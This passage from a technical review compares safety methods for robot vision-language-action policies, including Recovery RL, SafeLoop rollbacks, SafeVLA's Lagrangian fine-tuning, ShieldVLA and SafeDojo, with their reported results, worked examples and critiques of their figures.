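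The task policy then learns by trial and error, and its objective contains only reward. The recovery policy's objective contains only the critic's risk estimate, which it tries to minimise. At each step, the robot executes

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a_t^{\text{task}}$ and $a_t^{\text{rec}}$ are the actions that the two policies propose and ε is the risk threshold. Both policies and the critic keep learning from the resulting experience.

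Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the task policy has to be trained on the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy overrides it. Suppose the task policy proposes moving left through an obstacle, and the recovery policy moves the arm back instead. The training data then pair "left" with the outcome "the arm moved back", so the task policy learns that proposing "left" makes no progress. When the researchers recorded the executed action instead, the task policy rarely succeeded.

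They compared the method with five others that train one policy for reward and safety together:

- A reward penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each violation.
- Lagrangian relaxation adds the critic's risk estimate to the policy's training loss, with a weight that adjusts during training.
- Risk-sensitive policy optimisation does the same with a weight that shrinks to zero.
- Reward-constrained policy optimisation subtracts the weighted risk estimate from the reward.
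- The method of Srinivasan and colleagues combines Lagrangian relaxation with a filter that rejects risky actions.

All methods except the reward penalty used the same critic architecture and the same recordings. The score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations over all of training, with one added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated domains and 3 times higher on a physical robot.

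Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the results for each domain without giving the values, but they report how much data each domain used and when violations happened. They tested two recovery policies, a network that maps states directly to actions and a planner that uses a learned model of how the world responds.

| Domain | Recorded steps (violations) | Result against the joint methods | Violations while the recovery policy was active (direct / planning) |
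|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 (455) | Better with both recovery policies | Almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 (778) | Better with both | Almost no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 (1,163) | Better with both | 83% / 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 (3,466) | Better with both | 72% / 58% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 (363) | Clearly better only with planning | 95% / 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 (896) | Clearly better only with planning | 55% / 27% |
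| Physical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 (649) | Better than Lagrangian relaxation, the only joint method run | 0% / not run |

The last column helps show whether the critic or the recovery policy failed. In block lifting, the critic had almost always flagged the danger before a violation, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent it or took over too late. On the physical robot, every violation happened while the critic rated the action as acceptable, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

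The size of the advantage is uncertain. Another version of *Recovery RL* (2020) reports an advantage of 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on a different physical task. A ratio with violations in the denominator also varies widely when violations are rare. For example, a method with no violations scores four times as high as one with three violations and the same number of successes.

These results tell us little about VLA policies. The networks for the simpler domains had two hidden layers of 256 units, and each policy learned one narrow task, mostly from scratch. The comparison covers violations during that learning. The task policy also adapted to the filter, which a frozen policy can't do. If the recovery policy backs the gripper away from the glass and returns control to π0.5, π0.5 may reach for the glass again, and the two can alternate until time runs out. A learned recovery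 policy can also fail in states that its training data do not cover, and errors in the critic affect it too, because it has learned only to minimise the critic's estimate.

### Returning to a stored position

The robot can also recover by returning to a position it passed through earlier, when nothing was wrong. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) chooses such positions before the robot starts work, using a vision-language model to mark moments in the demonstration videos such as "the grasp has just closed". When the robot's successive plans begin to disagree sharply, the controller moves the arm back to the latest marked position it has passed and deletes the queued actions, so that the robot doesn't resume the plan that caused the trouble. The arm moves there directly, which Zheng and colleagues consider safe because nothing stood in the way in their tasks. If something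 did, such as a glass on the table, the controller would need to retrace the earlier path or use a motion planner.

Returning the robot to an earlier point in a task doesn't give the policy a new way to complete it. In tests with π0 and other policies, *CARE* (2026) reports only limited improvement from returning to the end of the previous stage, and much larger gains from training on corrective movements. That training changes the policy's weights, so a team that wants to keep them frozen can't use it.

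### How SafeLoop works

In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a learned critic, stored positions and a new query to the frozen policy. They first collect episodes from the frozen policy and label two types of hazard. Body-level hazards are collisions, a stuck arm and uncontrolled motion. Object-level hazards are drops, topples and disturbances of objects that aren't part of the task. Because hazards are rare, the training set contains extra examples from the moments just before a hazard.

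The critic is a small trainable network on top of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, which stays frozen. It receives three frames of camera images and joint readings, the instruction and the action that the policy proposes. Its four outputs are a probability and a time for each type of hazard. The probability is that a hazard occurs within the next τ steps. The training target for the time is

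$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{\tau}\min(t_* - t,\; \tau)$$

where $t_*$ is the step at which the next hazard occurs. If τ were 40 and the gripper were going to hit the glass in 10 steps, the target would be 0.25. If no hazard were coming, it would be 1.

A second, much smaller network, the decider, reads these outputs about once a second, along with the arm's recent joint positions and a few facts such as whether a stored position exists. It does not see the images. It chooses one of three actions:

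1. It lets the policy continue.
2. It records the current joint positions as a waypoint.
3. It triggers a rollback.

In a rollback, the controller selects the stored waypoint with the lowest predicted risk and plans a collision-free path to it. If it finds no valid waypoint or path, it rejects the rollback. Once the arm arrives, the system queries the policy again. Lou and colleagues call a waypoint safe if its predicted risk was below a threshold. This is a weaker condition than membership in the safe set of reachability theory, because it does not prove that the robot can avoid a violation from that waypoint.

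The decider learned in simulation by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completed tasks and penalties for hazards and unnecessary interventions. It began by imitating a hand-written rule with fixed risk thresholds, and the rule's influence faded to zero during training.

### What SafeLoop achieved

Lou and colleagues wrapped SafeLoop around three policies, π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA with a faster fine-tuning recipe). They ran 24 LIBERO tasks with 16 random seeds each, for a total of 384 episodes per method. Some of the tasks came from LIBERO-90, which the policies had not seen in fine-tuning.

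With SafeLoop, the share of OpenVLA-OFT episodes with a body-level hazard fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while the success rate was 68.2%, compared with 67.7% without it. For π0.5, the share of episodes with a body-level hazard fell from 8.3% to 3.6%. The most detailed results are for π0. The comparisons with SAFE and the reinforcement learning baseline appear to use π0 as well, since their SafeLoop figures are identical to the π0 results.

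| Method | Success | Body-level hazard | Object-level hazard | Hazards per 1,000 policy steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% | 1.21 |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0.22 |
| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% | 0.25 |
| SAFE, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% | 0.24 |
| Decider without a critic | 53.9% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 0.32 |
| SafeLoop, resampling instead of rollback | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% | 0.53 |
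| SafeLoop, fixed thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 0.25 |
| SafeLoop, no images | 42.7% | 14.6% | 21.9% | 0.60 |
| SafeLoop, one frame | 43.7% | 16.1% | 19.8% | 0.61 |

SAFE is a failure detector that reads a VLA policy's internal features. It does about as well as SafeLoop on body-level hazards, leading by 0.8 points with backtracking, or three episodes out of 384. SafeLoop does better on object-level hazards, which affect about 26 of its episodes and 38 of SAFE's. Lou and colleagues explain that SAFE's risk score often rises only after the robot has dropped the object. SAFE's backtracking also uses up steps, so some episodes run out of time. SafeLoop's rollbacks do not count towards the policy's step limit, which may account for part of SafeLoop's small lead in success.

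Resampling cut object-level hazards by more than half but body-level ones by only a fifth. Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to situations such as a wedged arm, where moving the arm back frees it reliably but trying a new action from the same position does not. Stopping at every alarm brought the success rate close to zero, while SAFE followed by a stop reached 56.3%. This suggests that how often the alarm goes off matters as much as the response to it.

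The learned decider adds less than the rest of the system. When fixed thresholds replaced it, about eight more episodes had a body-level hazard, eight more had an object-level one, and success was 1.3 points lower. Lou and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and differences of this size could be due to chance. The critic's inputs matter much more. Without images, or with only one frame, success fell by about 16 points and hazards were at least twice as common as with the full system. A single frame shows that the gripper is near the glass but not whether it is approaching or moving away.

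The real-robot tests covered cloth folding, cup stacking and putting a toy in a drawer, with 25 episodes per task. They used a critic retrained on labelled real images and the unchanged decider from simulation. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and success stayed close to that of the unaided policy.

Rollback returns the arm to an earlier position but does not undo changes to the scene, such as spilled water or a broken glass. The simulated results may slightly overstate how well rollback works, because the simulator restores a saved state when the normal return movement fails. A physical robot can't do that, and Lou and colleagues do not report how often the simulator did.

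A deterministic policy can repeat the same error after every rollback. If it always approaches the mug from the left when it sees this table, it will do so again from the stored position, because it receives almost the same image. A policy that samples its actions may avoid the error, but only if it sometimes reaches from the right. SafeLoop limits the number of rollbacks and enforces a pause between them, so the robot does not loop forever. A team that uses it still has to decide what the robot does at the limit, such as putting down the pan and calling a person.

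## Adding safety costs to the policy's own training

If a frozen policy always reaches for a mug from the left, it will do so again after every rollback. Constrained fine-tuning is meant to remove that behavior by changing the policy's weights.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added safety costs to the training of SPOC, a policy for a simulated mobile robot that drives through houses and picks things up with an arm. SPOC had first learned to imitate shortest paths in simulation. At each step it receives two camera images and an instruction and chooses one of 20 fixed actions, such as driving 20 cm forward or moving the arm by 2 cm.

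### Turning safety rules into costs

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Safety-CHORES with three tasks. The robot has to find an object in Safety-ObjNav, pick up an object in front of it in Safety-PickUp, and do both in Safety-Fetch. They define violations with five rules called safety predicates. Each is a short program that reads the simulator's state and returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.

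| Rule | The program returns 1 when |
|---|---|
| Corner | the robot collides with something in a spot where little of the surrounding floor is reachable |
| Blind spot | the robot collides with an object that it saw recently but no longer sees |
| Fragile collection | the robot touches and disturbs an object in a dense cluster |
| Critical point | an object that a tiny push could move, such as a knife on a table edge, shifts or falls |
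| Dangerous equipment | the robot touches and disturbs an item on a list of hazards, such as a saw |

The 1 becomes the cost, which the corner and equipment rules assign to the step where the violation happens. The other three rules depend on a sequence of events and assign the cost to its last step. If the robot bumps a table and the knife falls a second later, the cost goes to the later step, and training has to link it to the earlier bump. Zhang and colleagues leave better cost assignment to future work.

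Costs add up over an episode, so a robot that pushes against a door frame for 40 steps can collect a cost of 40. The rules are also cruder than their names suggest. The published check for fragile collections detects only crowding, so it would flag a heap of cushions as well as a tray of glasses. To find critical points, the program pushes every object with about 0.2 newtons, checks what moves and then restores the scene, a procedure that isn't possible in a real kitchen.

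### How the multiplier steers training

Zhang and colleagues train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. After a batch of episodes, PPO estimates an advantage for each action: how much better things went after it than the policy could expect from that state. SafeVLA estimates one advantage for reward, $\hat A^r$, and another for cost, $\hat A^c$. A positive cost advantage means that more violations followed than expected. Leaving aside PPO's limit on how far one update can go, the training signal for an action is

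$$\hat A = \frac{\hat A^{r} - \lambda\,\hat A^{c}}{1+\lambda}$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training makes actions with a positive signal more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ grows.

Suppose the robot squeezes past a crowded shelf on the shortest way to its target. The reward advantage of this movement is 1.0 because it saves time, and its cost advantage is 0.8 because things tend to fall off the shelf. At λ = 0.5, the combined signal before the division is 1.0 − 0.4 = +0.6, so the policy learns to squeeze past more often. At λ = 2, it is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the policy learns to go around. The sign changes at λ = 1.25.

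Training also sets λ. After each round it compares the average cost per episode, $J_C$, with the budget $b$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C - b)$$

Here α is a step size, and λ never drops below zero. For Safety-ObjNav, Zhang and colleagues chose a budget of 2.32, a fifth of the cost the policy reached when trained on reward alone. With an observed cost of 6.0 and α = 0.05, λ rises by 0.05 × 3.68 = 0.18. If the cost stayed at 6.0, five rounds would take λ from 0.5 past 1.25, and the policy would start to avoid the shelf. Somebody still has to choose the budget. The loss also adds all five kinds of cost together, so a bump in a narrow corner counts as much as a falling knife.

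### SafeVLA against reward alone and fixed penalties

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training SPOC further. FLaRe uses reward alone, FLaRe-RS subtracts the safety costs, scaled by a fixed weight, from the reward, and SafeVLA uses the multiplier. Success means completing the task, with or without violations, and cost is the average total safety cost per episode.

| Method | ObjNav success | ObjNav cost | PickUp success | PickUp cost | Fetch success | Fetch cost |
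|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Training on reward alone can make a robot more dangerous. On Safety-Fetch, FLaRe raised success from 14% to 60.5% but tripled the safety cost. The fixed penalty cut FLaRe's safety cost by more than half on two tasks, but success fell by 7 and 16 percentage points. On Safety-PickUp, the penalty did not lower the safety cost. In a separate test with several fixed weights, the adaptive multiplier reached a higher success rate than any fixed weight that met the same cost limit.

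The abstract reports an 83.58% cut in cost against FLaRe and a 3.85% gain in success. The cost figure matches the results only if one adds up each method's costs on the three tasks before comparing them (62.8 for FLaRe, 10.3 for SafeVLA). Safety-Fetch accounts for most of both sums. The reductions on the individual tasks are 85%, 95% and 81%, which average 87%. The gain in success is relative. Average success rose three percentage points, from 78.0% to 81.0%, and these rounded results give a relative gain of 3.9%. SafeVLA's cost on Safety-Fetch is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues give it as 8.084 in their main results and 8.984 as the baseline for a later test. With the higher value, the overall reduction would be 82%.

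Zhang and colleagues also report that SafeVLA eliminated every episode with a cost above 10 and that its worst episodes had one thirty-fifth the cost of FLaRe's worst. That can hardly apply to Safety-Fetch, where the average cost is above 8. The accompanying statistics are consistent with a sample of about 190 episodes, roughly the number in one task. In the same data, costly episodes tend to be failures, with a correlation of −0.39 for FLaRe and −0.18 for SafeVLA. They conclude that safety no longer depends much on success. The weaker correlation misses their 1% significance threshold (p = 0.014) but would pass the more common 5% threshold, so some dependence probably remains.

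### What the results depend on

The results depend heavily on the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same multiplier in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, the cost on Safety-ObjNav was 5.0 instead of 1.9, slightly worse than FLaRe-RS, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. A policy can only learn to avoid violations that occur during its training. In the mug and glass example, developers therefore have to train it with many glasses next to many mugs.

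Zhang and colleagues set the cost budget at 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's cost, or about 1.2, 2.3 and 5.8. Tighter budgets produced lower costs, though the tightest one reduced success slightly. The method also lowered costs for other robot policies, including EmbCLIP and Embodied-Codebook, while their success stayed stable.

One test of whether safe behaviour carries over to unfamiliar surroundings changed the colours, lighting and materials of the test houses, first separately and then all together. On Safety-ObjNav, success fell by about 4 points on average. The cost rose from 1.85 to between 2.49 and 3.21, above the budget of 2.32 in all four conditions but still about a quarter of FLaRe's cost in unchanged houses. On the other tasks, new colours raised the cost most, from 0.4 to 1.8 on Safety-PickUp and from 9.0 to 15.3 on Safety-Fetch. The training budget therefore applies to the average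 cost in scenes like those in training, and a change of colours alone can push the robot over it.

Another test used tasks that the robot could not complete, with unfamiliar goals and instructions. FLaRe's safety cost rose to 71.7 per episode, compared with 14.6 for SPOC and 2.2 for SafeVLA. The policies without safety training kept colliding while they made no progress. SafeVLA's policy explored cautiously for a while and often stopped moving when it found no way forward. This is the right response to an impossible task, but it would count as a failure on a difficult task that could be completed.

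Zhang and colleagues retrained and tested the policy only in simulation. They had no suitable robot for hardware tests. They expect the retrained policy to transfer to real robots because SPOC itself succeeded in 56% of real-world trials after training only in simulation, but that figure doesn't measure how often it hit things.

### The size of the retrained policy

SPOC is far smaller than π0.5 or OpenVLA. Zhang and colleagues do not state its parameter count, but their training settings list a transformer with three encoder and three decoder layers, each 512 numbers wide. If the feed-forward part of each layer is four times as wide, as is usual, the six layers hold about 19 million parameters. The pretrained image and text encoders add more, but the headline results very likely come from a policy with well below a billion parameters. SPOC also chooses one action at a time from a short list,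 while π0.5 plans a second of continuous motion.

Later papers that use SafeVLA as a baseline provide some evidence on larger policies. *SafeDojo* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports results for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy built on the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, after retraining with SafeVLA's approach. On SafeLIBERO, the tabletop benchmark with added obstacles, the retrained policy completed 45.0% of episodes without touching an obstacle, compared with 39.0% before retraining. With 800 episodes, that is a real improvement, but it is much smaller than the one on Safety-CHORES.

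### Objections to a budget on the average

The budget limits only the average cost, so a single episode can still exceed it. Hu and colleagues, who built the AEGIS filter, object that such training treats safety as a soft objective. Nothing keeps the robot within a boundary at run time, and its behaviour depends on what the policy outputs. Zhang and colleagues largely agree, writing that reliable real-world behaviour will also need external measures such as physical barriers or filters.

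Tayal and Nambi (2026) add in *ShieldVLA* that the multiplier can oscillate. This happens because λ keeps rising while the cost is over budget, and the policy takes several rounds to respond. When the cost drops, λ is higher than necessary and comes down slowly. In the example above, a cost of 1.0 against a budget of 2.32 lowers λ by only 0.07 per round, so undoing a single rise of 0.18 takes almost three rounds. Meanwhile the policy trains under too heavy a penalty. Once λ has fallen far enough, the policy again gains more reward from violations than it loses to the penalty, and the cycle can restart. The final policy's behavior then depends partly on where in the cycle the developers stop training.

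They also worry that the penalty makes the policy too timid, because it applies in every state, including those with no hazard nearby. Even where the cost advantage is zero, dividing by 1 + λ shrinks the reward signal, to a third of its size at λ = 2. The evidence for timidity is mixed. SafeVLA's success rate did not fall on any Safety-CHORES task. But in the SafeDojo team's tests, the OpenVLA-OFT policy retrained with SafeVLA's approach succeeded less often on the long tasks (38.0%, down from 45.0%) and took 13% more steps. Its success rate held steady or rose in the other three task groups.

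### Using a critic only during training

ShieldVLA keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the penalty in every state with a switch. It trains a critic that estimates the reachability value, which is negative when no later response could prevent a violation. The critic learns alongside the policy, from a store of past steps that retains rare dangerous moments. For each observation $o$, the method passes the policy's average action $\bar a$ to the critic and chooses the training signal accordingly:

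$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\zeta(o)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \beta\,(1-\zeta(o))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}\big], \qquad \zeta(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q^{s}(o,\bar a) > \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$ is the ordinary PPO loss for the task. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}$ is $-Q^s(o,\bar a)$, so reducing it pushes the action towards higher safety values.

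In the kitchen table example with δ = 0.2, the critic might return 0.6 while the gripper is half a metre from the glass. The policy then learns only to reach the mug quickly. When the gripper comes close to the glass and the value falls to 0.1, the task reward no longer applies. The policy instead learns to make the small change in movement that would raise the value, perhaps a few millimetres to the right. The weight β works much like a Lagrange multiplier and rises while episodes exceed a cost budget. It affects only the steps that the critic has flagged, so a high β does not slow the arm in open space.

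After training, developers discard the critic and run the policy alone. ShieldVLA is therefore an internal design, although its training requires the same kind of critic as a latent safety filter.

The critic needs a safety margin for every image it learns from. Tayal and Nambi obtain it from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model (smaller scorers had trouble with rare frames). For a wheeled robot, the model answers five questions about each image with a score between 0 and 1:

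- how close the nearest obstacle is
- whether the robot is moving towards an obstacle
- whether it is touching one
- how much of the obstacle is hidden
- how much room the robot has to manoeuvre

Tayal and Nambi pass a weighted sum of the answers through a logistic regression, which they fit to one label per episode recording whether anything unsafe happened. The margin is negative when the fitted probability of danger exceeds one half. Nobody has to label individual moments, but the labels also mark the harmless first seconds of an unsafe episode as unsafe.

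### ShieldVLA's results

Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA in five simulated environments, with 200 test episodes each. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot completed the task without any violations, which is a stricter definition than that of Zhang and colleagues.

| Environment and policy | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA cost | Cost reduction |
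|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles, small custom controller | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% |
| Wheeled robot, OmniVLA | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES navigation, SPOC | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% |
| Safety-CHORES fetching, SPOC | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder, OpenVLA-OFT | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% |

Under the stricter definition, SafeVLA's success rate on navigation is 59%, compared with the 86.5% that Zhang and colleagues report, with nearly the same safety cost in both tests. If the two tests are comparable, about a third of SafeVLA's successful navigation episodes and almost half of its successful fetching episodes contain at least one violation.

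ShieldVLA reports an average cost reduction of 57% in its abstract, but the simple mean of the five reductions is 47%. The mean is 57% only if the cost in the car environment is zero. Tayal and Nambi describe it as zero in one sentence, but they report 1.30 in both their main results and their repetition with three training runs. The claimed average gain of 13 points in success matches the results.

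The improvement over SafeVLA is clearest for the arm and the wheeled robot. It is less clear on Safety-CHORES navigation, where the costs differ by 0.38, ShieldVLA's cost has a standard deviation of 0.23 between training runs, and SafeVLA has only one run. A runtime filter in the same comparison had a lower cost there than either policy but succeeded far less often. In three of the five environments, ShieldVLA's policy completes the task without a violation in fewer than half of the episodes.

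In one of two ablations, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic and the scores for the wheeled robot but replaced the switch with a penalty in every state. Success fell from 54% to 33%, and the safety cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. The penalty version had about the same success as SafeVLA (34%) at roughly half its cost. So the critic seems to account for most of the reduction in cost relative to SafeVLA, and the switch for most of the gain in success, at least in this one environment.

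In the other ablation, a plain signal that only records whether the robot collided replaced the scores from the vision-language model:

| Environment | Success, collision signal | Success, image scores | Cost, collision signal | Cost, image scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
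| Arm | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

On the wheeled robot and the arm, the collision signal made the policy safer but much less capable. Tayal and Nambi explain that the signal gives no gradual warning, so the switch fires too early and the policy gets too little practice at the task. On fetching, the collision signal instead led to higher success and higher safety cost. The scores are therefore not better in every case, but they may keep a critic-trained policy from becoming too cautious.

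The results also depend on the threshold δ. In the car environment, raising it from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82, while success rose from 42% to 46%. At 0.15, the cost was 0.08 and success was 41%. The main results used an even higher threshold but had a cost of 1.30, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

ShieldVLA's policy also held up better than SafeVLA's under new colours and lighting. When both changed, SafeVLA's safety cost on navigation rose from 1.82 to 3.27, while ShieldVLA's fell from 1.44 to 0.77. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more cautious about unfamiliar images and steers the policy into recovery. But the policy runs without its critic, so any caution that helped was more likely already in the policy's weights. All five environments are simulated, and Tayal and Nambi expect to have to recalibrate the image scores and the threshold for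 a physical robot.

### Practising inside a predicted video

Reinforcement learning requires the robot to make mistakes. SafeVLA's training took 15 to 25 million simulated steps per task, which would be impractical on a physical arm near fragile objects. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that physical trials are expensive and that an exploring robot can do real damage, a problem that chatbot developers don't have.

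SafeDojo trains the policy inside a world model, a version of the video generation model Wan 2.2 fine-tuned to predict what the camera will see if the robot carries out a given action chunk. The policy, again OpenVLA-OFT, proposes 16 trajectories from the same starting image, in chunks of eight steps. For each chunk, the world model generates eight future frames, and the next chunk starts from those frames.

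A classifier scores the generated frames for task success. For the cost, a small network takes the world model's internal state before the chunk and the chunk itself, and predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the eight steps. This is essentially a safety critic with a short horizon. The cost of a whole trajectory is the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities. If an 80-step trajectory has a contact probability of 0.9 at 16 steps and zero elsewhere, its cost is 0.9, far over the method's budget of 0.2, whereas the mean over all steps would be 0.18, just within the budget. A brief touch can still stay within the budget, since two steps at 0.9 and zero elsewhere give a cost of only 0.11.

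Training then uses group relative policy optimisation, which compares the 16 trajectories with one another instead of using learned estimates of expected reward and cost. Each trajectory's score is its reward minus its cost multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier η, with both reward and cost measured relative to the group's average. Training makes the higher-scoring trajectories more likely. The multiplier η follows the same kind of rule as SafeVLA's λ, with a step size of 0.05.

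SafeDojo tests on two levels of SafeLIBERO. On Level I the obstacle is near the target, and on Level II it is further away but in the robot's path. All training data came from Level I. The real-robot tests placed a box in the way in five tasks, with ten trials per task. The safety rate below is the average share of Level I episodes without any obstacle contact, and safe success means completing the task without contact.

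| Method, all on OpenVLA-OFT | Level I safety rate | Level I success | Level I safe success | Level II safe success | Real success | Real safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS filter | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 30.5% | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA's approach | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 40% | 36% |
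| WMPO, world model without safety cost | 64.4% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52% | 18% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% | 49.6% | 76% | 70% |

On Level I, SafeDojo's safe success rate is 8 points higher than that of SafeVLA's approach. Most of the gain comes from completing more tasks, since the two safety rates differ by only 1.5 points. On Level II the two methods differ by one episode in 800. AEGIS avoids the most collisions but loses 20 points of success here, whereas π0.5 succeeded more often with the filter than without it in the tests by Hu and colleagues. The real-robot results strongly favour SafeDojo, with 35 safe successes in 50 trials against 18 for SafeVLA's approach, but the sample is small.

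In a test on one task, the starting value of the multiplier η made a large difference. Safe success was 38% when η started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The rule for adjusting η should correct a bad start, but training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. With a predicted cost of 0.10 and a budget of 0.2, η falls by 0.005 per update, so a run that starts at 0.6 is still at 0.5 after 20 updates. The developers therefore in effect choose the penalty by hand, and each value they try requires another training run. Keeping η fixed for the whole run lowered safe success on this task by only 2 points, or about one episode in 50.

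Keeping the predicted cost within budget also does not establish that the policy meets the original constraint in use, as the SafeDojo paper states. At the checkpoint the SafeDojo team selected, the predicted cost was half the budget, yet the policy touched an obstacle in 27% of Level I episodes. On held-out predicted video, the contact predictor ranks a step with contact above one without it 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the task group. But errors in the video accumulate from chunk to chunk, and the predictor's labels record only whether contact happened, not how hard it was or how narrowly the robot avoided it. World models can also wrongly predict harmless outcomes for hazards that their training data lack, as Seo and colleagues found with their simulated car.

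SafeDojo avoids unsafe trials on the physical robot. For each real task, the team added 50 collision-free demonstrations. Training still required examples of collisions, so the team used 750 simulated episodes with a collision for each SafeLIBERO task group. For a hazard that a simulator reproduces poorly, such as coffee spilling from a mug, a team would have to record accidents on a real robot or leave that hazard out of the safety cost.

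## Checking what each design does to the policy's abilities

When developers claim that a safety method preserves a policy's capabilities, they may mean that the weights are unchanged or that the robot still completes its tasks. Putting a frozen policy behind a safety critic guarantees only the first. Given the same images and instruction, the policy still proposes the same action chunks with the same probabilities. But the critic determines which chunks the arm executes, and this changes the images the policy receives next. Constrained fine-tuning changes the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that old abilities are preserved. It can also improve some of them, as SafeVLA did by raising success rates on its three training tasks.

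### How needless vetoes add up

A critic that wrongly vetoes 1% of harmless actions may seem accurate enough. But if an episode contains 200 decisions, all harmless, and the critic's errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless veto is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If a critic wrongly vetoes 1% of harmless actions, its errors are independent, and it makes 200 decisions per episode, about 87% of episodes contain a needless veto and the average episode contains two. The result depends heavily on how often the critic decides. π0.5 produces 20 chunks of actions in a 20-second task. At the same error rate, a critic that scored each chunk once would needlessly interrupt 18% of episodes, and one that scored all 1,000 actions separately would interrupt nearly every episode. To interrupt at most 5% of episodes with 200 decisions, a critic could wrongly veto only about one harmless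 action in 3,900.

Real errors are correlated because consecutive images look alike. A critic that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle will probably do so again a moment later. If needless vetoes came in runs of ten, only about 18% of episodes would contain any, but in those episodes the robot would face ten in a row and might never get past the shadow.

How much needless vetoes lower the success rate depends on how often the policy recovers from them. If one needless veto in ten turns a success into a failure, a policy loses about 18% of its successes at a 1% error rate over 200 decisions. If it is one in fifty, the loss is about 4%. SafeLoop left π0's success rate unchanged, so its rollbacks must have caused few failures or prevented about as many as they caused. Correct vetoes can also lower the success rate, because a policy sometimes completes its task by shoving the glass aside. This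 probably explains much of the drop in success rate from 88.0% to 83.0% under Bolla's simulator-based filter.

### Time limits and unfamiliar states

Vetoes take time, and most tests end an episode after a fixed number of steps. In the simulated arm environment that Tayal and Nambi used for ShieldVLA, the limit is 400 steps at 50 steps per second, or eight seconds. If the arm took two seconds to retreat after each veto, two needless vetoes would use half of that time. For their wheeled robot, the limit is 100 steps in training and 400 in testing, so the same filter could cause many timeouts under the shorter limit and almost none under the longer one. A filtered policy's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers state the limit and whether recovery counts towards it.

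A veto can also leave the robot in a state absent from the policy's training data. Demonstrations mostly show an uninterrupted reach for the mug, and rarely an arm that stops four centimetres short, rises, and starts again with the mug slightly turned. The policy is trained to imitate recorded movements in recorded situations, which barely constrains what it does elsewhere. One odd movement then leads to an even less familiar image, and the errors can compound. This problem occurred with AEGIS on LIBERO's long tasks.

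Engineers can measure this effect separately from the critic's errors by placing the robot in positions recorded just after vetoes, switching the filter off, and counting how often the frozen policy still finishes the task. If it rarely does, a more accurate critic will help only by vetoing less often.

### What fine-tuning can erase

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks often damages a policy's other skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) describes a test in which a policy learned one of three LIBERO tasks from demonstrations. As training went on, the policy improved on the new task but got worse on 20 tasks from its original training. With too much training, it began to get worse at the new task too.

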